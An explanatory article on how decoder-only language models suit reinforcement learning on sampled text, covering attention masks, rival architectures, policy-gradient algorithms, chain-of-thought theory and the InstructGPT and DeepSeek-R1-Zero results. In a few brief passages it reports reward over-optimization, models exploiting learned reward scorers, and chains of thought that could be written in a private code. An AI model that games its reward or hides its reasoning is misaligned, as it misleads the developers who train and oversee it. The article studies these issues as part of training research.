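# Autoregressive decoders and reinforcement learning on sampled outputs

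## Sampled text, causal decoders and the question at issue

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes new text by sampling from them. Most of the leading models built since 2022 share a layout and a late stage of training. In the layout, called decoder-only, a single stack of network layers handles both the user's prompt and the model's answer, and each position in the text can draw only on the positions before it. In the training stage, called reinforcement learning on sampled outputs, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update makes the better ones more probable. The idea that this layout and this training suit each other, and that the fit explains why rival layouts nearly disappeared among leading models, combines several claims. The usual argument for it relies on a fact about sampling that also holds for some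 of the rival layouts.

### Tokens, sampling and the causal mask

Language models work on tokens, which are word-sized or smaller chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) calls this procedure autoregressive, which is the standard term.

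*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes this word problem in its prompts, slightly shortened here: Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many does he have now? Suppose the model has so far written "5 + 6 =". It might give "11" a probability of 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 over "12", "10" and everything else (the numbers are invented). Sampling would then usually produce "11" and occasionally something wrong. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on all the earlier tokens. If the five tokens of "5 + 6 = 11" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the whole answer would have a probability of about 0.29. Most runs on the same prompt would therefore produce a different string of tokens, which might reach 11 another way or contain a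 mistake.

Each token has a vector, which the network's layers transform in turn. Only one operation, self-attention, lets one token affect another. Laus, Verdun and colleagues (2026) set out the arithmetic in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding*. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the query at position t with the key at every position i, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. Before the conversion, the layer adds a causal mask to the scores, which is zero where i is at or before t and minus infinity where i comes later. A score of minus infinity converts to a weight of exactly zero, so no token can influence an earlier one.

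During training, the causal mask lets the network predict every token of a document in one parallel pass, without access to the token it is predicting. During generation, the mask keeps the keys and values of past tokens fixed, so the program stores them in a key-value cache and computes only the new token at each step.

### One prompt through four layouts

A decoder-only model joins prompt and answer into one sequence and applies the causal mask throughout. In Roger's problem, the question comes after the "5", so the vector for "5" cannot depend on what the user wants to know. The answer tokens can draw on the whole prompt, but only through vectors computed under that restriction. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, called such a representation "unnecessarily limited". Wang, Roberts and colleagues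 agreed in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) that it is weaker, but weighed this against the simplicity of a single stack that treats all tokens alike.

A prefix language model removes the restriction by changing only the mask. Attention runs in both directions over the prompt, so the vector for "5" can already reflect the "how many now?" that follows. The mask is causal again over the answer, and the model samples "5", "+", "6", "=", "11" in order, one token at a time. Few people use this layout. Tay, a Google DeepMind researcher, writes in the blog post *What happened to BERT & T5?* that its intrinsic drawback is a problem with caching, though he thinks engineers can work around it. In a conversation, the model's earlier answer becomes part of the next prompt once the user replies. If the model is to read that whole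 prompt in both directions, the stored keys and values are no longer valid.

An encoder-decoder model, such as the original 2017 transformer or T5, has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes Roger's problem in both directions and turns it into a sequence of vectors, one per token. The decoder then generates the answer under a causal mask, and cross-attention layers let it use the encoder's vectors at every step. It samples "5", feeds the "5" back in, samples "+", and so on.

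A masked diffusion model instead starts with a row of masks, say five of them, with the length fixed in advance. In LLaDA, the model described in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the network predicts all the masked positions at once, keeps some of the predictions, masks the rest again and repeats. One option is to keep the predictions with the highest probability. A first pass might then fill in "+" and "=", a second "5" and "11", and a third the "6" between them. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) notes that a masked diffusion model can in principle fill the positions in any order, so choosing the order becomes a design problem. LLaDA has no causal mask and cannot use a key-value cache. It gives a bound on the probability of an answer, whereas an autoregressive model gives the probability itself.

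The line is less sharp in practice. Nie and colleagues also tried dividing the answer into blocks and filling the blocks from left to right, which restores part of the autoregressive order. These models are also no longer just small experiments. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, scored 65.9 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 65.4 for Meta's LLaMA3 model of the same size, before either had any instruction training. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters. Still, *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), which reports a better 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA, begins by acknowledging that the autoregressive approach dominates.

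Three of these four layouts generate Roger's answer in the same way, by autoregressive sampling. Tay complains that people often get this wrong, and insists that the decoder inside an encoder-decoder "is literally and fundamentally still a causal decoder". The three layouts differ in how they process the prompt, and the decoder-only layout uses the same stack and mask for it as for the answer. The argument that reinforcement learning needs a model that can sample an answer token by token and compute its probability can therefore count against masked diffusion, but it cannot favour decoder-only models over encoder-decoders or prefix models, which meet the requirement equally well. Any advantage over those two has to come from the single causal stack, through more efficient reuse of stored computation, simpler software, or the layout's effect on the model before reinforcement learning begins.

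Tay points out that encoder-decoder and decoder-only models can each be trained either to restore removed spans of text or to predict the next token. Readers tend to link each objective to one layout because T5, an encoder-decoder, was trained on the first and GPT models, which are decoder-only, on the second. A comparison between T5 and a GPT model therefore varies at least two things, the layout and the training objective.

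### Scoring the samples

In ordinary pretraining the model learns to predict text that people wrote, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from text it wrote itself. For example, the model might produce four sampled answers to Roger's problem, two ending in 11, one in 10 and one in 13. A scorer gives 1 to each answer ending in 11, which is correct, and 0 to the others, for an average of 0.5. A policy gradient update then changes the network's parameters to make the two answers that scored above average more probable and the other two less probable. Training repeats this process over many thousands of prompts, each time drawing new samples from the updated model.

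The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the sampled answer as a trajectory, the field's older word for a complete run of actions, with a single score at the end. It also notes that when a long answer receives one final score, it is hard to tell which tokens were responsible for the score.

The score can come indirectly from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Lambert's example is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, where one answer talks about the Apollo program and lunar landing and the other about a special rocket and two astronauts who came home safely. People can pick the second answer as better, even though it would be hard to write a formula for what makes it better. Developers train a separate network, the reward model, on many such choices, so that the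 gap between two answers' scores predicts which one people would prefer. They then use it to score the samples. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and Lambert gives over-optimization as the main difficulty of the method, meaning that the model being trained learns to score well on the proxy rather than to give answers people would prefer. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model limits this problem. Lambert adds that much of the "human" feedback now comes from other AI systems.

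The reward model is unnecessary when a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which reports a set of openly documented models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It kept the RLHF objective, including the penalty, but replaced the reward model with a verification function. For Roger's problem, the function compares the last number with 11; for code, it runs tests. These checks are exact, but they usually cover only the end of the answer.

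A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, for example that Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 and 6 make 11. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that eight worked examples of this kind in the prompt were enough to make very large models reason in the same style. The method used no reinforcement learning, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. In control experiments, the gain vanished when the model wrote a row of dots as long as the needed equation in place of the reasoning, and also when the reasoning came after the answer. At least for those models and problems, both the content of the reasoning and its position mattered. This fits how an autoregressive model works, because a token can depend on the reasoning only if the model has already written it.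 A masked diffusion model may instead settle the "11" first and fill in the steps around it.

Wei and colleagues also read samples from LaMDA, a Google model. Among 50 chains that reached the right answer, two had faulty reasoning and were right by luck. Among 50 that reached a wrong answer, 46% were nearly correct, with a minor slip such as a calculator error, and the rest had serious faults of understanding or coherence. A verifier that checks only the final number would give the two lucky chains full reward and all the wrong chains zero, including the near misses. In RLVR the chain of thought is part of the trajectory, so the update makes its tokens more or less probable along with the answer, even though the score depends only on the answer. RLVR therefore raises a question about the reasoning as well as the answers. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window"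 into the model's behaviour, but said that fully characterizing the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

### Three claims

The idea that decoder-only models and this kind of training suit each other can mean that the method works on causal decoders (compatibility), that it works better or more efficiently there than on other layouts (comparative advantage), or that this is why decoders prevailed after 2022 (historical causation). Each claim could be true without the next. The method could work equally well on other layouts. Even if it works better on decoders, that may not be why they prevailed, since laboratories could have chosen them for other reasons and discovered the fit afterwards.

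The claim that causal decoders are compatible with reinforcement learning on sampled text requires the least evidence. Successful training runs establish it, without any comparison to other architectures, provided that the improvement carries over to problems outside the training set.

Testing a claim of comparative advantage requires experiments that give different layouts the same data and rewards, and match the models on either size or computation, since matching both is not possible. The T5 paper explains that an encoder-decoder with L layers in each stack has about as many parameters as a decoder-only model with 2L layers, but takes about as much computation to run as one with L, because each token passes through only one of the stacks. Wang and colleagues matched computation, so they compared an encoder-decoder of 11 billion parameters with decoders of 5 billion. *Encoder-Decoder or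 Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls that kind of doubling "arguably unfair" and instead compares curves of quality against size and computation, for models from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. Decoder-only models made better use of computation in pretraining. After instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example tasks, the encoder-decoders matched or beat them on the test tasks and ran more efficiently. The study included no reinforcement learning, so it does not settle the comparative claim.

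Comparing published models will not settle the question either. LLaDA performed slightly worse than LLaMA3 after both had been tuned to follow instructions, and Nie and colleagues attribute the gap to having done no reinforcement learning on LLaDA. If they are right, the gap comes from the training rather than the layout.

The historical claim needs dated evidence of what the builders knew and why they chose decoders, and the dates fit it poorly. In April 2022, Wang and colleagues wrote that most recent large language models were causal decoders. The survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) dates the shift to decoders to the release of GPT-3 in 2020, and Zhang and colleagues attribute it mostly to the success of the GPT models. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), which appeared a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the BigScience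 collaboration justified its choice of a decoder-only model by performance on unfamiliar tasks immediately after pretraining. It knew that encoder-decoders did better on many tasks after fine-tuning, and it did not give reinforcement learning as a reason for its choice.

So reinforcement learning can hardly have started the move to decoders. It could still have helped make the move permanent, by giving an advantage to laboratories that already had good decoders and removing the incentive to go back. This claim is more plausible but harder to test, because the evidence would mostly be encoder-decoder projects that nobody began.

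## What theory says reinforcement learning needs from a language model

To train a language model by reinforcement learning on sampled text, the training program must be able to draw answers from the model and compute how a small change to the network's parameters would change the probability of an answer it has already drawn. The program also needs a score for each answer, but it doesn't need access to how the scorer computes it.

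### From expected reward to an update

Write x for the prompt, y for a complete sampled answer, p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to that answer, and R(y) for its score. Training tries to raise the expected reward J, the average score over everything the model might write:

J = Σ p(y | x) R(y), summed over all possible answers y.

The gradient, written ∇, collects the slope of a quantity with respect to each parameter of the network. The score of a given text does not depend on the parameters, so only the probability has a slope:

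∇J = Σ ∇p(y | x) R(y).

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because there are far too many possible answers. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, gets around the problem with an identity from calculus. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇p = p ∇log p. Substituting this gives

∇J = Σ p(y | x) R(y) ∇log p(y | x).

Each term is now weighted by p(y | x), so the sum is an average over the model's own samples. The program can estimate it by drawing some answers, multiplying each one's score by the gradient of its log-probability, and averaging. This estimate is the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm that uses it is REINFORCE, from 1992.

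A one-token case shows that the formula works. Suppose the model answers Roger's tennis-ball problem with a single token, gives "11" a probability p of 0.9, and earns 1 for "11" and 0 for anything else. The expected reward is p, and its slope is ∇p. The program draws "11" in nine samples out of ten, on average, and records ∇p / 0.9 each time. It records zero for the other sample. The average of these records is ∇p, which equals the slope of the expected reward.

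No gradient flows through the sampling step, because a tiny change to a parameter either leaves the drawn token unchanged or switches it to a different one. Training therefore can't backpropagate the score through the sampled text to the network. The policy gradient avoids this problem by treating the drawn tokens as fixed data and differentiating only the probabilities that the model gives them. It doesn't differentiate the scorer either, so the score can come from a unit test or a person's verdict. The resulting update is much like pretraining on the model's own text, except that each text has a weight, which can be negative.

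### Scoring a finished answer in one pass

An autoregressive model makes the log-probability easy to compute. The answer's probability is a product of token probabilities, by the chain rule, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Pretraining already computes terms of this kind. In *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026) regard this simple sum as the key to the success of policy gradients on language models. They contrast it with masked diffusion, where filling in the tokens in many orders can lead to the same text.

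Sampling "5 + 6 = 11" takes five runs of the network, since each run needs the token from the one before. Scoring the answer afterwards takes only one run, because the program can feed in the prompt and the whole answer together. The causal mask ensures that the network computes the same probability for "11" as it did during sampling, apart from small numerical differences between sampling and training software. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a decoder-only transformer so that one run over n tokens returns a next-token distribution at all n positions. An answer of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 10,000 sequential steps to sample but one parallel pass to score, and one backward pass gives the gradient of all 10,000 terms.

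### Baselines and groups

The plain policy gradient is correct on average but noisy. Suppose four answers score 101, 100, 100 and 101. The update pushes all four up by nearly the same amount, and the small difference that matters shows only after averaging over many samples. Subtracting a baseline b from each score removes most of this noise. The expected gradient stays the same as long as b does not depend on the answer it applies to. The extra term is b Σ ∇p(y | x), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a baseline for each prompt, the gradient for a whole answer takes the same form as the classical one for individual actions, so the older theory still applies.

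Algorithms differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which early RLHF projects mostly used, trains a second network of similar size to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, does not use this network. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

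If four answers have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. REINFORCE leave-one-out, a similar method, subtracts the average reward of the other three answers from each answer's reward. This gives +2/3, −2/3, −2/3 and +2/3, which differ from the first set of advantages only in scale.

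Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong than subtracting the mean alone would. If only one of the four answers had been right, for example, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' −0.58. The RLHF Book reports a proposal to drop the division because of this weighting, but notes that the rare success on a hard problem may be the most useful sample in the batch.

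### Reusing samples

Long answers take a long time to sample, so programs often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step, the current model differs from the one that generated the answers. The importance ratio corrects for this difference. If the current model is 1.3 times as likely to generate an answer as the sampling model was, the answer should count 1.3 times as much.

The table follows a three-token answer through one update.

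| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability when sampled | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Probability after the update | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.132 |
| Importance ratio | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.32 |

PPO and GRPO use the ratio together with a limit on how far one batch can move the model. They maximize the smaller of two quantities: the ratio times the advantage, and the same product with the ratio clipped to a range around 1. A clip of 0.2 gives a range from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the answer in the table has an advantage of +1. If the clip applies to each token, as it normally does in PPO and GRPO, the first two ratios are inside the range and the third is at its upper limit. If the clip applies to the whole answer, the ratio of 1.32 is above the range, so the objective stays at 1.2 and its gradient is zero. With an advantage of −1, the smaller quantity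 is the unclipped −1.32, so the update keeps lowering the answer's probability, which has risen when it should have fallen.

The reward is for the whole answer, so the exact correction is the product of the token ratios, 1.32. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that the token version is a first-order approximation to this. Adding up the token changes gives 1 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.30, which is close to 1.32. The approximation gets much worse as answers get longer. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, no token comes near the clipping limit, but the sum gives 11 while the true ratio is about 21,000.

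The exact ratio is hardly usable at that size, because a few answers would dominate the batch. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes one ratio per answer, because each answer gets one reward, and uses the geometric mean of the token ratios to keep it comparable across lengths. In the example, that mean is about 1.10, well inside the range. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this mean isn't the exact correction either. It describes a choice between the bias of token ratios and the variance of the full product, and proposes a cumulative ratio that it shows is unbiased and has lower variance than the full product.

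Clipping by token also affects rare tokens more than common ones. A token whose probability rises from 0.010 to 0.013 has a ratio of 1.3 and gets no further gradient, while a token at 0.9 cannot exceed a ratio of 1.11. The RLHF Book warns that a rare token may be the key step of a solution, and that the model then learns this step slowly.

The clip limits how far the model moves within one batch but resets with the next, so the model can still drift far over thousands of batches. A penalty on distance from the starting model limits this drift. To compute it, the program also scores each sampled answer under a frozen copy of the starting model, again in one pass, and subtracts that log-probability from the current model's. If the table's first row were the starting model and its second row the current one, the difference would be log 1.32, or about 0.28. Averaged over the current model's samples,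 this difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. PPO usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, and GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Many RLVR projects now omit the penalty, which makes some sense when the reward comes from checking the answer rather than from a model of human taste that the policy could learn to exploit.

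### What the other layouts share

The requirements so far are the same however the network processes the prompt. The program never scores the prompt's tokens, so a prefix language model can read them in both directions and still score the answer in one pass. An encoder-decoder model needs one encoder pass over the prompt and one decoder pass over the finished answer. Ratios, clipping, drift penalties and group baselines all follow from the token probabilities, which all three layouts provide exactly. All three can also avoid repeating work on the prompt during group sampling. If a program draws sixteen answers to one prompt, an encoder-decoder model can run its encoder once for all sixteen, just as a decoder-only model can reuse the prompt's cached keys and values.

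The layouts begin to differ only in longer exchanges.

Suppose a model reads a question, reasons, calls a search tool, reads the result, reasons again and answers, and the user then asks a follow-up. The policy gradient extends easily to this case. The trajectory's probability now includes the probabilities of the tool's result and the user's reply, but these don't depend on the network's parameters, so their gradients are zero and they drop out. In code, a mask of ones and zeros marks the tokens the model wrote, and only those tokens contribute to the sum.

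A decoder-only model with causal attention can append each new piece of text and keep using its cache. The finished trajectory, including all turns and tool results, is one sequence, and one pass over it reproduces every probability the model used while sampling.

A prefix model that reads the whole history in both directions before each turn loses both advantages. Every tool result invalidates its cache, the problem Tay described for conversations. Scoring is also awkward, because the model's first stretch of reasoning needs causal vectors when the program scores it as output and two-way vectors when it serves as context for the second stretch. One ordinary pass cannot compute both, so the program has to split the trajectory into one training example per turn. An encoder-decoder that moves the whole history into the encoder at each turn has the same difficulty.

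Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and each of ten tool calls adds 1,000 more, counting both the reasoning and the result. A causal stack processes each of the 11,000 tokens once. A model that reprocesses the full history before every stretch of writing processes 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 11,000, for a total of 66,000. With twenty calls, the totals are 21,000 and 231,000. The gap grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, and it occurs in both sampling and training.

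Both layouts can be changed to avoid this. In a prefix model, the tokens of each incoming message can attend to one another in both directions and to all earlier text, which stays fixed. Old vectors then stay valid, and one pass can score the whole trajectory, since the model never has to predict the incoming messages. An encoder-decoder can encode only the first prompt and feed tool results and later messages to its decoder, or it can encode each message separately and append the new vectors to the old ones. These designs lose some of the two-way reading that motivated the layouts, and they need more complicated masks and software. A single causal stack can reuse old vectors and score the trajectory in one pass without any special design.

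A decoder-only model also loses this advantage when earlier parts of the history change. If the software deletes old reasoning to save space or replaces it with a summary, the decoder-only model too must recompute everything after the edit.

### Why written steps add computation

Long trajectories take a lot of compute, so it matters whether the reasoning in them helps the model compute its answer. Complexity theory shows fairly clearly that it can in idealized models. One run of a transformer with L layers performs at most L sequential rounds of computation. A longer input adds parallel computation within each round, but it doesn't add rounds. If the model writes a token and reads it back, the next run can build on the last one.

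Suppose a model is given n instructions for rearranging five cups in a row and must work out where each cup ends up. It can write the order after each instruction, so that each step needs only the last written order and one new instruction. If it must answer immediately, it has to combine all n instructions within its fixed number of layers.

The problems that such shallow computation can solve form a class called TC⁰. They are the problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays constant as the input grows, whose number of gates grows only polynomially, and whose gates can take majority votes. Earlier proofs showed that transformers without written steps stay inside TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out what different numbers of steps add. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain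 is slight, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem where it would help. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads its input once. The cup problem can be solved by such a machine. If the number of steps grows polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time.

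The proof has the model imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract computer, one step per token, using the text as external memory. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains, the written tokens record the machine's state and the contents of its tape, and the model adds up past movements to find the machine's current position on the tape.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result using circuits. A constant-depth transformer that writes T steps can compute anything that a circuit of size T can. They also trained models on four tasks. Adding numbers modulo a fixed value, which is easy to do in parallel, needed only one layer. Shallow models that answered directly failed at composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, but models that wrote out the steps solved these tasks with few layers. Basic arithmetic and equation problems show the same pattern.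 To answer them directly, a fixed-depth transformer would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, but a constant-size one can solve them by writing out the derivation.

The claim that written steps add power depends on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the class containing all finite automata. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the length, idealized attention that averages over the best matches, and a change to how the layers normalize their inputs. Li and colleagues keep precision constant but let the vectors grow with the logarithm of the length. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, get closer to real models by using standard attention and rounded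 numbers, but they let depth and width grow slowly with the context. They also find that a model can be smaller if it periodically summarizes its reasoning, because its size then depends on the memory the task needs and not on its running time.

Merrill and Sabharwal say in a footnote that their construction adapts easily to an encoder-decoder. The extra computation comes from autoregressive sampling, which all three layouts use.

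The results so far show that suitable parameters exist. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) study what a trained transformer can do without the content of its chain of thought, and their theorems hold for any training method. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. Replacing the chain with filler or a repetition of the question lowers accuracy to the ceiling or below. On the hardest tasks of this type, the ceiling is no better than guessing. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model beyond the ceiling only by changing what it writes.

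Their experiments used a relative of the cup problem, the 60 even permutations of five objects. Small transformers with chains solved the problem at every length tested, from 8 to 128 steps, but did no better than chance without them. The results were the same with GRPO, PPO and leave-one-out training. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy when He and colleagues erased their chains. This drop shows that the models rely on their chains, but because the ceiling of those problems is unknown, it doesn't show that the problems require chains. The theorems also don't require the chain to be readable or honest, so a chain written in a private code would satisfy them too.

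Even if such chains exist, training may not find them. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) ask when a model that learns from short chains will continue correctly on longer ones. They prove that, with a fixed vocabulary, standard ways of encoding position and an idealized model of learning, this can be guaranteed only for problems inside TC⁰, the class the model was already limited to without a chain. The obstacles are copying and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. The guarantee extends beyond TC⁰ if the vocabulary can grow with the problem, so that each memory cell has its own label, and if the chain records changes of value. In tests, such labels and change records also helped pretrained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Whether a model gains the theoretical power of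 written steps therefore depends on how it lays them out, and reinforcement learning has to find a good layout or inherit one from pretraining.

### Why answers grow longer

Models often write longer answers as reinforcement learning proceeds. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when the extra computation is unnecessary, so the need for more serial steps on harder problems does not always explain the growth.

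Tsilivis and colleagues mainly study parity, the task of deciding whether the number of ones among d bits is odd or even. A shallow transformer can represent the solution, but learning it from questions and answers alone is believed to take exponentially many examples. Learning it is easy if the examples show the running parity after each bit. They mixed the two kinds of example, so that a proportion p were long examples showing the steps and the rest gave only the answer.

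After pretraining, the models wrote long, correct answers with probability p. Otherwise they wrote short answers, which were guesses and were right half the time. Always choosing the most probable token produced short answers whenever p was below 1/3, so accuracy stayed at chance. The threshold comes from the second token. After writing the first bit, the model continues the chain with probability 2p/(1 + p) and stops with probability (1 − p)/(1 + p), so continuing is more likely only if p exceeds 1/3.

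Reinforcement learning increases the proportion of long answers. Suppose the program samples answers and trains only on the correct ones. It keeps all the long answers but only half of the short ones, so the odds of a long answer double with every round. Starting from p = 0.25, one round gives 0.4, which is already over the threshold, while starting from p = 0.01 takes six rounds. In experiments with 50 bits and p = 0.25, pretraining on more than ten million sequences left accuracy at chance. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 100% within a small number of samples, while the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50. Long answers became more common because they were correct more often, although length itself was not rewarded.

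The formal proof covers a simpler case than the experiments. It replaces the transformer with a series of linear predictors, uses a reward that checks the whole chain, and assumes that the pretraining data contains correct long examples and that these are not exponentially rare. Tsilivis and colleagues saw similar behaviour with GRPO and a reward for the final answer only. They also saw it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, after first training it on data in which only 5% of the examples included reasoning. That model kept improving past the level of one trained on full reasoning throughout. The doubling argument does not explain this, and they attribute it to material from the model's original pretraining.

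The experiments used decoder-only transformers, but the argument requires only a model that samples long and short answers in the proportions found in its training data, and a method that favours the correct ones. An encoder-decoder should therefore behave the same way.

### One score for a whole trajectory

The formula that makes the method general also makes it inefficient. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, and GRPO spreads it evenly over the answer. If a model makes a mistake on line three, notices it on line forty and finishes correctly, the update reinforces the mistake along with the correction. This evens out only over many samples, as updates both raise and lower the probability of tokens that appear equally often in good and bad answers.

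Longer answers make the averaging slower. Suppose one token in a 10,000-token answer decides the outcome and the rest are irrelevant. Each irrelevant token still adds a random push with an average of zero. The variances of these pushes add up, so their combined standard deviation is about 100 times that of a single push, while the useful signal stays the same. This estimate is crude, because pushes from different tokens may affect different parameters and interfere less than this estimate assumes, but it helps explain why long trajectories call for large batches.

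PPO uses its second network to estimate how much each step contributes. Suppose the network predicts a 50% chance of success before the model writes that two cans of 3 make 6, and 90% afterwards. That step then gets an advantage of +0.4. If the next step is "5 + 6 = 12" and the prediction falls to 10%, that step gets −0.8. Accurate predictions would largely solve the credit problem, but the network has to learn them from the same sparse rewards, and according to the RLHF Book, researchers have not settled on a good way to train it. Another approach is to score each reasoning step, which requires a scorer that can judge steps.

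How a program averages over tokens also affects how strongly each token is corrected. The usual GRPO formula divides each answer's contribution by its length. In a small example from the same book, each token of a four-token answer gets a weight of 0.25, and each token of a seven-token answer gets 0.14. A longer wrong answer therefore receives a weaker correction per token. This is a second way training can favour length, and it is unrelated to better reasoning.

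Reinforcement learning is most limited when every sample fails. If all the rewards in a group are equal, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, a group of sixteen contains no success about 85% of the time. For one it solves once in a thousand, even a group of 64 contains no success 94% of the time. A fixed baseline would make the failed answers less likely, but it would not indicate what to write instead. Tsilivis and colleagues hit this limit when training small models to multiply seven-digit numbers, with worked solutions in a tenth of the examples. Pretraining failed in all three attempts to teach the models to use the worked solutions, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify.

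More samples, easier problems or partial credit can all help reinforcement learning. But it can only learn from successes that the starting model already produces occasionally, and how often it produces them depends on pretraining. If a causal decoder-only model learns more from pretraining for the same money, it would succeed more often at the start of reinforcement learning.

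## Training results on decoder-only models, from human preferences to long reasoning

### InstructGPT

Before 2022, researchers had used RLHF on language models mostly for narrow tasks such as summarizing text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to the wide range of requests that customers were sending to GPT-3, OpenAI's decoder-only model. They trained their models, called InstructGPT, in three stages. First, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on good answers written by 40 contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used PPO to train the fine-tuned model against this reward model on 31,000 prompts.

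Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which has the same architecture. When the two models were the same size, contractors chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. These figures combine the effect of reinforcement learning with that of the first training stage, fine-tuning on human-written examples. Against a version of GPT-3 that had gone through only that first stage, InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time, so the later stages added a good deal.

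Labellers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. The model could also follow some instructions about code or in languages other than English, though both were rare in its fine-tuning data. When it had to keep to a supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. It got worse on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

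### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

InstructGPT learned first from human demonstrations and then from a model of human preferences. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used neither to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It had been pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens but had no instruction training. They gave the model a short template with instructions to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another.

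The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer, which a program checked, and one for using the tags properly. It did not depend on the content of the reasoning. Guo and colleagues avoided a learned reward model because they had seen models exploit such scorers in long training runs.

The team trained the model with GRPO for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question, making about 5.3 million answers over the run. The penalty on distance from a reference model was small, and the team replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point by the end of training.

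The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average score of human competitors. Taking the most common answer among several attempts gave 86.7%. The earlier preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reported single-attempt accuracy of 71.0% after training, while the other two figures were the same.

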